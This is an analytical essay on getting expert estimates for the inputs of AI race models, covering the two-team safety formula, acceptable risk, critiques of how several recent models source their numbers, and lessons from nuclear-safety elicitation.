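# Expert elicitation of the inputs to AI race models

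## What a race model asks for and how experts are asked

An AI race is a contest between companies or states to be the first to build AI powerful enough to give its owner a large advantage over others. A race model is a mathematical model of such a contest in which teams can finish sooner by skipping tests and precautions, but doing so makes their system more likely to cause a disaster. Researchers use race models to work out how dangerous a race would be and what would reduce the danger, such as a longer lead for the team in front or less hostility between the teams.

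AI race models need numerical inputs, most of which nobody can yet measure well. Risk analysts in older fields with the same problem turned to structured expert elicitation, in which experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity under a fixed, documented procedure meant to limit bias. How much this could help with AI races depends on which inputs the models need, and a model with two teams is enough to show them.

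### Two teams that know where they stand

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Its model gives each team two numbers. Capability, c, is how good the team is at building AI. Safety, s, which the team chooses, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Once a team has won, the losers' precautions have no effect on the outcome.

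In this model, a team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. To their surprise, more information tended to make the race more dangerous. The case of two teams that know both capabilities can be solved by hand.

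The model below adds two symbols, d and t, to the one by Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, disaster has value 0 and a team gives up exactly one unit of capability for total safety. Here disaster has value −d, so it can be worse by any amount. The symbol t is the lead a team gives up for each unit by which it cuts the chance of disaster, where one unit is the change from certain disaster to none. Because t can vary, safety can require giving up a little capability or a lot. A team's score becomes c − t·s.

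The team in front is the leader and the other is the follower. The lead, L, is how far ahead the leader is in capability when the race ends. If the leader has chosen safety s₁, the follower can either accept second place or cut its own safety far enough to win.

1. If the follower accepts second place, it gets 1 − e with probability s₁ and −d with probability 1 − s₁. Its expected payoff (the average weighted by probability) comes to s₁(1 + d − e) − d.
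2. To overtake, the follower has to make up the lead by skimping. Each unit of safety it drops adds t to its score, so its safety must fall just below s₁ − L/t. It then wins, with an expected payoff of (s₁ − L/t)(1 + d) − d.
3. Overtaking beats second place when (s₁ − L/t)(1 + d) is larger than s₁(1 + d − e). The terms in s₁(1 + d) cancel, which leaves s₁·e > (L/t)(1 + d).
4. The leader can therefore raise its safety to the point where the two sides are equal, and no further.

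That point gives the leader's safety, with a cap at 1 because nobody can be safer than totally safe:

leader's safety = min(1, L(1 + d) / (t·e))

The chance of disaster is 1 minus that figure.

With d = 0 and t = 1, the formula reduces to min(1, L/e), which is what Armstrong and colleagues found. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model to study a pledge by AI firms to donate a large share of any extreme profits. It gives the same result, with the winner's safety equal to the lead divided by enmity when the lead is smaller than enmity, and 1 otherwise.

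The formula describes only the safest equilibrium. In equilibrium the follower's safety is s₁ − L/t, which gives both teams the same score, and the leader wins ties. The leader would lose if it added precautions, and the follower gains nothing by cutting its own further, as long as the leader's safety is no higher than the formula's value. The same holds if both teams lower their safety by the same amount, down to the point where the follower takes no precautions and the leader's safety is L/t.

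Choosing the safest of these equilibria is partly a convention. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft on races between states, also follows it in a model that can have several equilibria, and describes the results as best cases. A stronger reason comes from another early draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022). In its model, luck plays a part, so the team with the higher score will probably win but may not. When both teams know both capabilities, this race has a single equilibrium. As the effect of luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety in that equilibrium approaches min(1, L/e), its level in the safest equilibrium of the race without luck.

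### Acceptable risk

The value of winning, e, is how much better an actor thinks it is to win safely than to see the rival win safely. It looks like a separate input from d, the badness of disaster. In the formula, though, they appear only as the ratio e/(1 + d), and that ratio has a plain meaning. Give the follower a choice between losing safely, which is worth 1 − e, and winning for sure with a chance r of disaster, which is worth (1 − r) − r·d. The two are equally good when

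r = e/(1 + d)

So r is the largest chance of disaster the actor would take to win for sure instead of losing safely. Call it the acceptable risk. The chance of disaster in the race is then

risk = 1 − L/(t·r)

as long as L/t is smaller than r, and zero beyond that. L/t is the cut in the chance of disaster that the leader could buy by spending its entire lead on precautions. The leader can afford total safety only if its lead buys a cut at least as large as the risk the follower would accept.

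Suppose L = 0.2, t = 1, e = 0.8 and d = 0.5. These values could describe a six-month lead if each cut of ten percentage points in the chance of disaster took three months. The acceptable risk is 0.8/1.5, or 0.53, so the follower would accept a 53% chance of disaster to win instead of losing safely. The leader's safety is 0.2/0.53, or 0.375, and the chance of disaster is 62.5%.

Suppose the leader tries to do better and sets its safety at 0.5. The follower can now overtake with a safety just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about −0.05, against −0.15 in second place. It overtakes, and the chance of disaster is 70% where the leader had hoped for 50%. At a leader's safety of 0.375 both options are worth −0.2375 to the follower, and the temptation is gone. (The most reckless equilibrium for the same inputs has a leader's safety of 0.2 and a risk of 80%, so the choice of equilibrium matters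 too.)

For the same lead and technology, the chance of disaster depends heavily on how bad the follower thinks a disaster would be. With d = 0, the follower's acceptable risk is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 75%. With d = 3, the acceptable risk drops to 0.2, which the lead is just large enough to offset, and the chance of disaster is zero.

Any race model with three outcomes (disaster, a safe win and a safe win by the rival) needs only one number to describe a competitor's payoffs, which is why e and d merge here. A payoff scale has no natural zero or unit, so a modeller can fix the values of two outcomes for convenience. The remaining number is where the rival's safe win falls between the other two. Armstrong and colleagues set disaster at 0 and a safe win at 1, so their enmity is already the acceptable risk. Bova and colleagues interpret an enmity of 0.4 as regarding another firm's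 win as 40% as bad as a disaster. A firm with that view would accept a 40% chance of disaster to avoid losing.

The same ratio appears in a model with a quite different structure. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, two states each choose whether to race or pause, and the winner depends partly on luck. Their payoffs are 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for losing control of the AI, so W corresponds to e and C to d. The paper derives four thresholds for C above which a state prefers to pause. Each can be rearranged so that W and C appear only as the ratio W/(1 + C).

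Splitting acceptable risk into e and d therefore adds nothing to the calculation. It may still help the people who supply the numbers, since some will find it easier to think about the value of winning by itself. It also shows when a disagreement doesn't matter to the race, because two experts can differ over both e and d and still arrive at the same r.

### Facts about the world and facts about a mind

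| Input | Symbol | Meaning | Worked case | A fact about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | L | How far the front-runner is ahead when the race ends | 0.2 | the world |
| Price of safety | t | Lead given up per unit cut in the chance of disaster | 1 | the world |
| Value of winning | e | How much better an actor thinks it is to win safely than to see the rival win safely | 0.8 | an actor's mind |
| Acceptable risk | r | Largest chance of disaster an actor would take to win for sure instead of losing safely | 0.53 | an actor's mind |

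A modeller who has r does not need e, but one who starts from e also needs d, which is another fact about an actor's mind.

The lead and the price of safety have true values that don't depend on what anyone believes. People can eventually check an expert's forecast of the lead. The price of safety is harder to determine, because even after a race an observer sees only one outcome, not the odds that produced it or the odds under different precautions. But it still depends on how the technology works, and experiments on today's systems provide some evidence about it.

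The value of winning and acceptable risk are a different kind of input. The follower acts on how bad it thinks defeat or disaster would be, so the formula uses that belief even if it is mistaken. Roussel and colleagues likewise say of their C that states act on the cost they perceive. To find out where perceptions are heading, they look at open letters, new government safety institutes and polls, including a 2023 YouGov survey in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. That evidence may show the direction of change, but it does not give a value of C for any government, and a government's leaders may not share the public's worries.

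Only the follower's e and d matter in the two-team formula, provided the leader would rather win than lose. The model assumes that the leader knows the follower's acceptable risk, which a real leader would have to guess. If it guessed too low, it would take too much care and lose to a rival that took less. An expert asked about acceptable risk is therefore supposed to estimate what risk the follower's decision-makers, perhaps a handful of officials in a foreign capital, would accept. The wording of the question matters a lot, because the expert can easily report a personal view of what risk is tolerable instead.

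Because the formula multiplies and divides its inputs, halving L, doubling t or doubling r each halves the leader's safety, unless the cap at total safety applied before the change. If an expert's range for any one input spans a factor of four, the leader's safety also spans up to a factor of four, so the width of the range matters at least as much as the best guess.

### Getting numbers out of experts

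Elicitation begins with choosing experts, and a race model needs them from several professions. People who follow chips, data centres and model releases are best placed to estimate the size of the lead. Safety engineers know most about how much safety work slows development, and those who study the governments or companies in the race know most about how much risk each would accept. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post from a team building a model of the debates over existential risk from AI, also notes that who counts as an expert depends on the question. The team distinguishes skill at proposing ways to think about a problem from skill at prediction, and suspects that generalist forecasters are better at prediction. The best of these, known as superforecasters, have a record of accurate predictions in past tournaments.

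The same post warns that asking when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is little use if respondents mean different things by the phrase or doubt that it means anything. It recommends starting with a pile sort, a technique from anthropology, before asking for numbers. Experts group cards bearing the field's terms and explain their groupings aloud, which shows where they use one word for different things. "Lead" would be a good term to include. One expert might take it to mean months, another a ratio of computing power, and a third the gap in test scores between the best public models. If the lead L is in months, the time t that safety work takes must also be in months for L/t to be meaningful.

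Next, each expert answers alone, which guards against anchoring, the pull of whatever number somebody mentions early. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest values he or she thinks plausible, and a stated confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then see one another's answers, usually without names, which makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. They discuss the differences and answer again. The Delphi method follows this pattern, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction.

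The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant now used for AI risk. The research organisation SaferAI adopted it for its risk models, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes some of the practical choices. Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval. The same experts estimate every quantity in a model, because estimating one helps them estimate the next. This would be awkward for a race model, because a specialist on Chinese politics who is worth asking about acceptable risk may be unable to estimate the price of safety.

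The last step is pooling, which means combining several experts' answers into one, most simply by averaging them. In a race model, averaging the experts' inputs can give a different result from averaging the model's outputs. Suppose L/t is 0.2, one expert puts the follower's acceptable risk at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.9. Averaging the inputs gives r = 0.5 and a 60% chance of disaster. Running the model once for each expert gives 0% and 78%, which average to 39%. Neither expert believes the chance is 60% or 39%, and anyone planning for the race would probably learn more from the two separate results.

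Analysts can also give more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analysts know and the expert does not. An expert who gives twenty ranges with 90% confidence in each should have about eighteen that contain the true answer. The share that do is the expert's hit rate, and calibration is the agreement between hit rate and stated confidence. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true answer only half the time is overconfident and gives ranges that are too narrow. For race models, seed questions about leads are easy to write because there have been measurable leads between AI developers, but there are no past AI races on which to base seed questions about acceptable risk. Analysts would have to test experts on neighbouring subjects instead and rely on good calibration there carrying over.

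### When experts dispute the model itself

All of this assumes that the experts accept the model and are unsure only about the numbers in it. Under deep uncertainty, they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, puts catastrophic AI risk in this category because people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters. It also lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from domain experts as an obstacle to using Bayesian networks, a kind of model that links many uncertain quantities.

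In the two-team formula, disaster is certain when the teams are tied, because the smallest advantage decides the race and both teams drop every precaution to get it. Emery and colleagues think this is extreme, as is the assumption that only the winner's system can do harm. Their model has one parameter for how decisive a small advantage is and another for how much the losers' carelessness adds to the danger. A main finding, that teams who know each other's capabilities run a more dangerous race than teams who know only their own, depends on the first parameter. It holds when small advantages nearly decide the outcome and reverses when luck matters more. A later version, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), keeps the conclusion that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

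Even a small change in the question changes the inputs a model needs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns controls built into AI chips, models two states that have an agreement and may break it. Its inputs include the value of winning relative to keeping the agreement, the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and the chance that the first state to defect wins. That chance depends on how fast the other state detects cheating, and the two-team formula has no equivalent input.

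Elicited ranges do not cover this kind of doubt. The SaferAI methodology states that its intervals express an expert's uncertainty within the model. One remedy is to elicit the model's structure too. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes a plan to look for answers of the form "it depends" and build the dependence into the model. For example, an expert's forecast for computer hardware might depend on whether AI speeds up economic growth first. The plan also included entering doubts about long-range forecasting, and about the model itself, as separate uncertainties. Lohn (2026) takes a different approach in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepting that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but arguing that analysts need not always ask for it as probabilities.

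### No elicitation found for a race model

A short search in October 2026 found no published study that listed a race model's inputs and put them to a panel of experts under a full protocol, though it found several that come close. The search was too short to show that no such study exists.

Delphi studies about AI are fairly common. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 carried out between 2014 and 2024, and names health care, manufacturing and the general growth of AI capabilities as areas they covered. The team planning elicitations for its model of existential risk, which was not a race model, had tried its methods only internally when it wrote. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) combines a game-theoretic model with a Delphi procedure, but the game is about releasing AI models, and the "experts" are language models playing assigned roles.

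Roussel and colleagues built a race model but did not consult an expert panel. They assume that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they justify the figure from general surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that severe, and in an earlier survey the probability given to bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. Fifteen per cent is a reasonable choice within that range. But respondents were asked how AI would turn out in general, and the model needs the risk a state takes on when it races with standard precautions instead of pausing.

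## Three race models and the source of their numbers

Without an expert panel, people who build race models can measure an input, borrow it from a survey or a forecaster, or assume it. They can also fit it by choosing a value that makes the model reproduce some behaviour they fixed in advance. Three recent models use all of these methods except measurement.

### A takeoff with three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs racing through a "takeoff", the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that arrives early has a better chance of a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe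 at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

The danger in any month grows with the capability of the AI and shrinks as safety researchers learn more. Slowing down therefore lets researchers learn more before the AI reaches each new level, but it also means the world spends longer with AI at each level. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month. It is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, H, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole takeoff. (The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).) At racing speed the value of a month is 0.083, which lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. The value of a month is close to the inverse of the price of safety, which is the time needed to gain a unit of safety.

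Each lab speeds up until the value of a month equals a hurdle:

hurdle = N·δ + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and δ is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much the labs prefer to arrive a month sooner. π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to own at the end. κ, the contest sensitivity, is how strongly an early arrival raises a lab's odds of winning the prize. Each lab bears only one Nth of the danger it adds, so the hazard has to fall N times as far before a lab finds waiting worthwhile. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab and maximised their joint payoff, the hurdle for waiting would be δ alone, because no lab could gain on another. With Gan's numbers, that hurdle is 0.25% a month, compared with 8.3% in the race.

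Racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they would take 69 months, with a chance of about 6%, and would spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the takeoff would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

Of the two headline durations, only the 69 months is a result. The 18 months is an input, and so is the 75%. Both come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a blog post of August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI progress. The group spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals for slowing AI development in the US. It declared itself highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would go and how hard it would be to keep AI under control. Then, "for the sake of example", it imagined what a set of official risk assessors might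 conclude:

- a full-speed takeoff would last 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover
- a regime in which outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it could reduce that to around 40%
- there would be three frontier companies.

Gan uses all four numbers and labels them as judgements, but gives the 40% a different meaning. In the regime that the AI Futures Project describes, a company that caught its AI misbehaving could withdraw it or switch to a safer design. Gan needs to know how quickly safety research reduces risk, and so treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause in capability work at the start of the takeoff. The rate of safety learning that would bring 75% down to 40% over those 12 months is 0.086 a month. The model therefore attributes the whole reduction to the pause, including whatever the assessors' other powers contributed.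 Gan says openly that this is a modelling assumption, but it affects the results a good deal. The racing labs run an 89% risk if safety learning is a quarter slower and nothing else changes, and a 44% risk if it is twice as fast.

| Input to Gan's model | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | Borrowed from the AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Borrowed from the AI Futures Project |
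| Chance of catastrophe with a safety regime | 40% | Borrowed, then treated as the effect of a 12-month pause |
| Number of labs | 3 | Borrowed from the AI Futures Project |
| Computing power that racing labs spend on capability research | 50% | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the industry's final value, π | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Discount rate, δ | 0.25% a month | Assumed |
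| Rate of safety learning | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
| Contest sensitivity, κ | 0.075 a month | Fitted to the assumed 50% |

Even the number of labs, which looks like the easiest of these inputs to get right, requires deciding which companies are at the frontier. With the other inputs unchanged, going from two labs to four raises the model's chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%.

### Working backwards to the prize

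The contest sensitivity, κ, is Gan's nearest equivalent to the value of winning, and it is not based on data about AI markets. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and solves for the κ that would make them do so. At 50%, the value of a month is 8.3%. Discounting and the shared danger account for 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, of that, and the contest must account for the other 7.5% or so. With three labs and π = 0.5, the term (N − 1)π equals 1, so κ is 0.075. A lab that arrived a year ahead of two level rivals would then have a 55% chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three were level.

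Economists often infer a motive they can't see from behaviour they can. Here the behaviour is itself an assumption, and the value of a month on the other side of the equation depends on the borrowed forecasts. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the value of a month at the same 50% research share drops to 1.7%, and the same arithmetic gives a κ of about 0.01. A lab with a year's head start would then have a 36% chance of the prize, barely more than a third. Changing only the chance of an AI takeover therefore changes the model's estimate of how much the market rewards an early arrival by a factor of nearly eight.

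The fitting also determines part of the paper's result in advance. If labs spend 50% by assumption, and discounting and the shared danger explain only 0.75% of an 8.3% hurdle, the contest must account for the rest. Gan points this out and offers a second measure, based on the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91% of that gap. Removing it second, after each lab counts all the danger its own research adds, closes 39%. The average is 65%. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the average is 44%, and each lab's failure to count the danger it imposes on the others explains more of the gap than the contest does.

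The 25% is a 2022 estimate by Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, of the probability that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan calls it a cautious low estimate. The model requires the risk given a full-speed takeoff, which should be higher than the average risk across all the ways the century might go.

If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, the model has no solution, because no contest sensitivity can make labs settle at 50%. At a risk of 10%, for example, the value of a month is only 0.63%. That is below the 0.75% hurdle that remains when there is no contest, so the labs would go faster than 50% even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, which are too low to use directly in the model.

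The fit also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, for a different reason. Spreading the same 75% over less time makes each month more dangerous, so a lab reduces its exposure by getting through the takeoff faster. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend 50% would do better to spend almost nothing or as much as it can than to match them. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model has produced medians of 9 to 18 months for the same period, so this 13-month threshold lies within the range of the forecasts. If κ stays at 0.075, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff still race, spending 95% of their computing power on capability research, the most the model allows.

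Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to only 53.6%, because the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1%. The 53.6% depends on Gan's assumption that half of baseline learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Five times as much safety computing therefore speeds up learning by only about 60%. An expert who thought safety research scaled better would get a lower risk.

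### Pausing or racing for superintelligence

Roussel and colleagues ask whether it could be in a superpower's own interest to pause work on superintelligence. In their two-state model, the winner's advantage, W, and the cost of lost control, C, play the parts of e and d in the two-team formula. W cannot exceed 1, where the winner takes everything, but C can be much larger. A state that pauses and still wins runs no risk. A state that races is more likely to win but causes a catastrophe 15% of the time when it does. The states also differ in capability, and a parameter σ sets how much luck matters. The combinations lead to four "worlds":

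- In Safe Harmony, C is so high that both states pause.
- In Preemption, C is too low to outweigh the fear of losing, and both race even if they expect it to end badly. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In Trust, each state would pause if the other did and race if the other did, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.
- In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

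The boundaries are easiest to read in terms of acceptable risk, which here equals W/(1 + C). For two equally capable states and σ = 0.1, the lower of the paper's two values, the formulas give Safe Harmony when acceptable risk is below 10%, Trust between 10% and 39%, and Preemption above 39%. Subversion, in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, requires a gap in capability. If the front-runner would win 88% of the time when both states raced, Subversion occurs whenever the acceptable risk of both states is between about 22% and 43%.

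Roussel and colleagues don't commit to a value of C, W, σ or the capability gap. They draw their maps with C and the gap on the axes, for W of 1 and 0.7 and σ of 0.1 and 0.2. This is sensible because nobody knows the true values, but the results depend heavily on σ. Two equal states are sure to pause when the acceptable risk is below 10% if σ is 0.1, and below 32% if σ is 0.2.

Only the 15% risk of catastrophe has a published source. The paper calls it an "evidence-based estimate", but it doesn't follow from the surveys cited. The paper shows no calculation from the surveys to 15%, and the survey figures can't be averaged because they measure different things. The 38% to 51% is a share of respondents, not a probability. It implies that the middle respondent put the chance of disaster at about 10% or less, and Gan cites the same survey for medians of 5% to 10%. The 31% counts merely bad outcomes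 along with extremely bad ones. None of these figures is about a state that races, so the surveys seem compatible with 5%, 15% or 31%.

The choice matters in this model because the number sets how much faster a racing state goes, as well as how dangerous racing is. A state that races while an equal rival pauses has odds of winning of e^(risk/σ) to 1. With σ at 0.1, that is 4.5 to 1 for a 15% risk, 1.6 to 1 for 5% and 22 to 1 for 31%. The table shows the effect on two equal states. The last column keeps the odds at 4.5 to 1 while the risk changes.

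| Chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins | Acceptable risk below which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Acceptable risk below which a state pauses even if its rival races | Same, with the speed gained by racing held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| 15% | 39% | 10% | 10% |
| 31% | 65% | 4% | 26% |

In the last column, a state is readier to pause when racing is more dangerous, as one would expect, but in the third column it is less ready. With a 31% risk, a state has to be very cautious before it will pause alone, because the rival it leaves to race is almost certain to win. This reversal comes entirely from using one number for both danger and speed. None of the surveys included a question about how much time a state would save by cutting corners, so they can't justify using the number for speed.

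### When the size of the disaster drops out

C is the most important variable for Roussel and colleagues, since a high enough value makes both states pause. Tan (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theory paper on the timing of deployment. In Tan's model, the size of the disaster does not affect when rivals deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks.

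Two players each decide whether to deploy first. The AI is worth V if it is safe, which it is with probability q, and deploying it costs I. The player that comes second gets a share S of the value. If the AI is not safe, both players lose D. The payoffs are:

- deploying first: (1 − S)·q·V − (1 − q)·D − I
- coming second: S·q·V − (1 − q)·D

The term (1 − q)·D is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first becomes the better choice once V is larger than

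I / ((1 − 2S)·q)

and D doesn't appear. Suppose the cost is 1, the chance that the AI is safe is one half, and the second player gets nothing. Each player will deploy as soon as the AI is worth 2. A player that had no rival, and so could avoid the danger by waiting, would hold off until V reached 12 if D were 10, and until it reached 102 if D were 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because there a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A bigger disaster makes the region wider without delaying anyone. Tan marks the present race between the US and China as a point inside the region, but does not estimate V, I, q or D.

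The algebra is correct, and the conclusion depends on what happens when a player holds back. In Tan's model, the rival then deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster, so holding back prevents nothing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with their 15% risk and two equal states, a state that pauses alongside a pausing rival removes a 12% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses while its rival races lowers the chance only from 15% to about 12%, since the rival will probably win anyway. The models therefore differ in how much an actor's own restraint lowers the chance of disaster. The larger this reduction, the more the size of the disaster affects the decision, and if the reduction is zero, the size is irrelevant. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, partly because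 the other two slow down somewhat in response.

Tan explains a similar disagreement with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation. In their model, rivals can settle on developing AI safely if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan argues that this describes the period before a race starts, when each side can still choose whether to join. Once a race is under way, Tan argues, each side takes the other's acceleration as given. That may be right for two rivals that are close to deployment. But Tan also says that a leader who could verify that its rival was far from deploying would go back to weighing the danger. Whether D matters therefore depends on the size of the lead and on whether the leader knows it.

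D matters again if a player thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Deploying first then also prevents a more dangerous deployment, which is worth D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. In the example above with D at 10, suppose a player gives its own AI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 45%. The extra benefit is 0.5, and the player will deploy once the AI is worth 1 instead of 2. If D is 20, it will deploy at any value. A player that thought its rival's AI was safer would be more willing to wait as D increased. So a five-point difference in beliefs about who is more careful can determine whether D speeds up the race, slows it down or has no effect. Those beliefs look more useful to elicit than D, and it is plausible that both sides think they are the careful one.

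Tan also needs D for some of the policy proposals. To make a player wait as long as society would want, a regulator would have to require it to put up 2D as security before deploying, because each of the two players would lose D in a disaster. The security grows in proportion to D, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay it for a disaster on the scale of human extinction. The alternative is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. With a cost of 1 and an even chance that the AI is safe, the required share is 45% when D is 10 and 49.5% when D is 100, and it never exceeds one half, however large the disaster. An analyst designing such a guarantee could therefore be wrong about D by a factor of ten and still set nearly the right share.

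### A race model with some data in it

Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft of a bachelor's thesis, comes closer to measuring inputs. In its more detailed model, two countries divide their output between consumption, computing power and safety, and the first to accumulate enough computing power builds AGI. The follower pays 1.6 times as much for computing as the leader, based on the US's advantage over China. Currie sets the amount of computing that AGI requires to match trends in computing prices and estimates of when AGI will arrive, such as about seven years if a country spends 2% of its GDP on AI and five years if it spends 4%. The price trends are data, but the arrival dates are forecasts. Currie puts enmity between the two countries at around 0.2 to 0.3 because Japan's GDP per head was about 77% of America's by 1980, which suggests that the losers of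 the Second World War were not treated very harshly. This is a thoughtful use of evidence, but it measures how one loser fared 35 years later, and a government deciding whether to race acts on how it fears it would fare. Currie gives no source for the 90% risk with no precautions. Even this model has better data on the lead than on safety or the value of winning.

### What a protocol would have changed

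With an expert panel, Gan would have replaced one group's illustrative numbers with several experts' ranges and run the model separately on each expert's numbers. Some experts would probably have given a takeoff shorter than 13 months or a risk below 11.8%, where the calibration has no solution, so the paper would have had to report how often this happens as well as where the limits are. For those inputs, it might even be enough to ask experts which side of the limit the value is on. The analysts would also have asked about a 12-month pause instead of using a number that the AI Futures Project gave for a different policy.

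The contest sensitivity, κ, would have changed most. It is hard to ask anyone for κ directly, but easy to ask how likely a lab is to win the market if it arrives a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other. An answer near 55% would fit the 75% risk, and one near 36% would fit the 25% risk. People who study technology markets could answer from the record of other industries, without any opinion on AI takeover. The 50% research share would then be a prediction rather than an assumption, and analysts could compare it with what labs do. If the labs spent 20%, the modeller would learn that something in the model was wrong. When κ is instead fitted to the 50% share, the model matches that share by construction.

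Roussel and colleagues would have had to split their 15% into at least three questions. One is the chance of catastrophe if a state wins after racing with standard precautions. Another is the chance if it wins after pausing, which is zero in the model, though many experts would put it higher. The third is how much time racing saves, which is a question for safety engineers. An elicitor would also have to express σ as something an expert can picture, such as how often a state that is a year behind would still win.

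Elicitation for Tan's model would have to start with the model's structure, before any numbers. An elicitor could ask specialists on each government whether, if the other side announced a six-month delay, this government would still deploy as soon as it could or would use some of the time for further tests. If all the experts said it would deploy anyway, their answers would support Tan's assumption, and the analysts would not need to ask about D, how bad a disaster would be. If the experts split, the analysts would need to run both kinds of model, and would need D only from the experts who think that holding back makes a difference.

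## Reactor safety and ice sheets: elicitation with scored experts

Decades before anyone modelled an AI race, nuclear engineers needed numbers that nobody could measure. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for useful statistics, but a regulator has to know roughly how likely one is and how much radioactive material would escape. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its trust in experts' ranges on a demanding procedure, which reviewers watch from start to finish. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, preferred to test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who did well. Ice-sheet researchers later used Cooke's method to forecast sea-level rise.

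### Accidents without statistics

NRC's first large risk assessment, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, had no comprehensive uncertainty analysis. Its successor, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), covered five US plants and is usually called by its report number, NUREG-1150. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, a new way of collecting expert judgement made a full uncertainty analysis possible. Analysts chose the issues they expected to contribute most to the risk, such as how often equipment would fail, how an accident would unfold and how radioactive material would behave, and asked experts about them. The answers went into a risk model, just as elicited inputs would go into a race model.

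Critics of earlier work had wanted clear principles for using expert opinion. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) describes the principles behind NUREG-1150. Analysts chose experts with diverse opinions, trained them to express beliefs as probabilities and recognise common biases, and documented everything. On some issues the project staff served as the panel, and NRC published a record of how they reached their judgements. Race modellers who can't afford a panel could at least publish a similar record of how they reached theirs.

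### Centre, body and range

Two large studies in the 1980s estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. NRC, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts. The committee's guidelines appeared in 1997. The current version is NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, from 2018.

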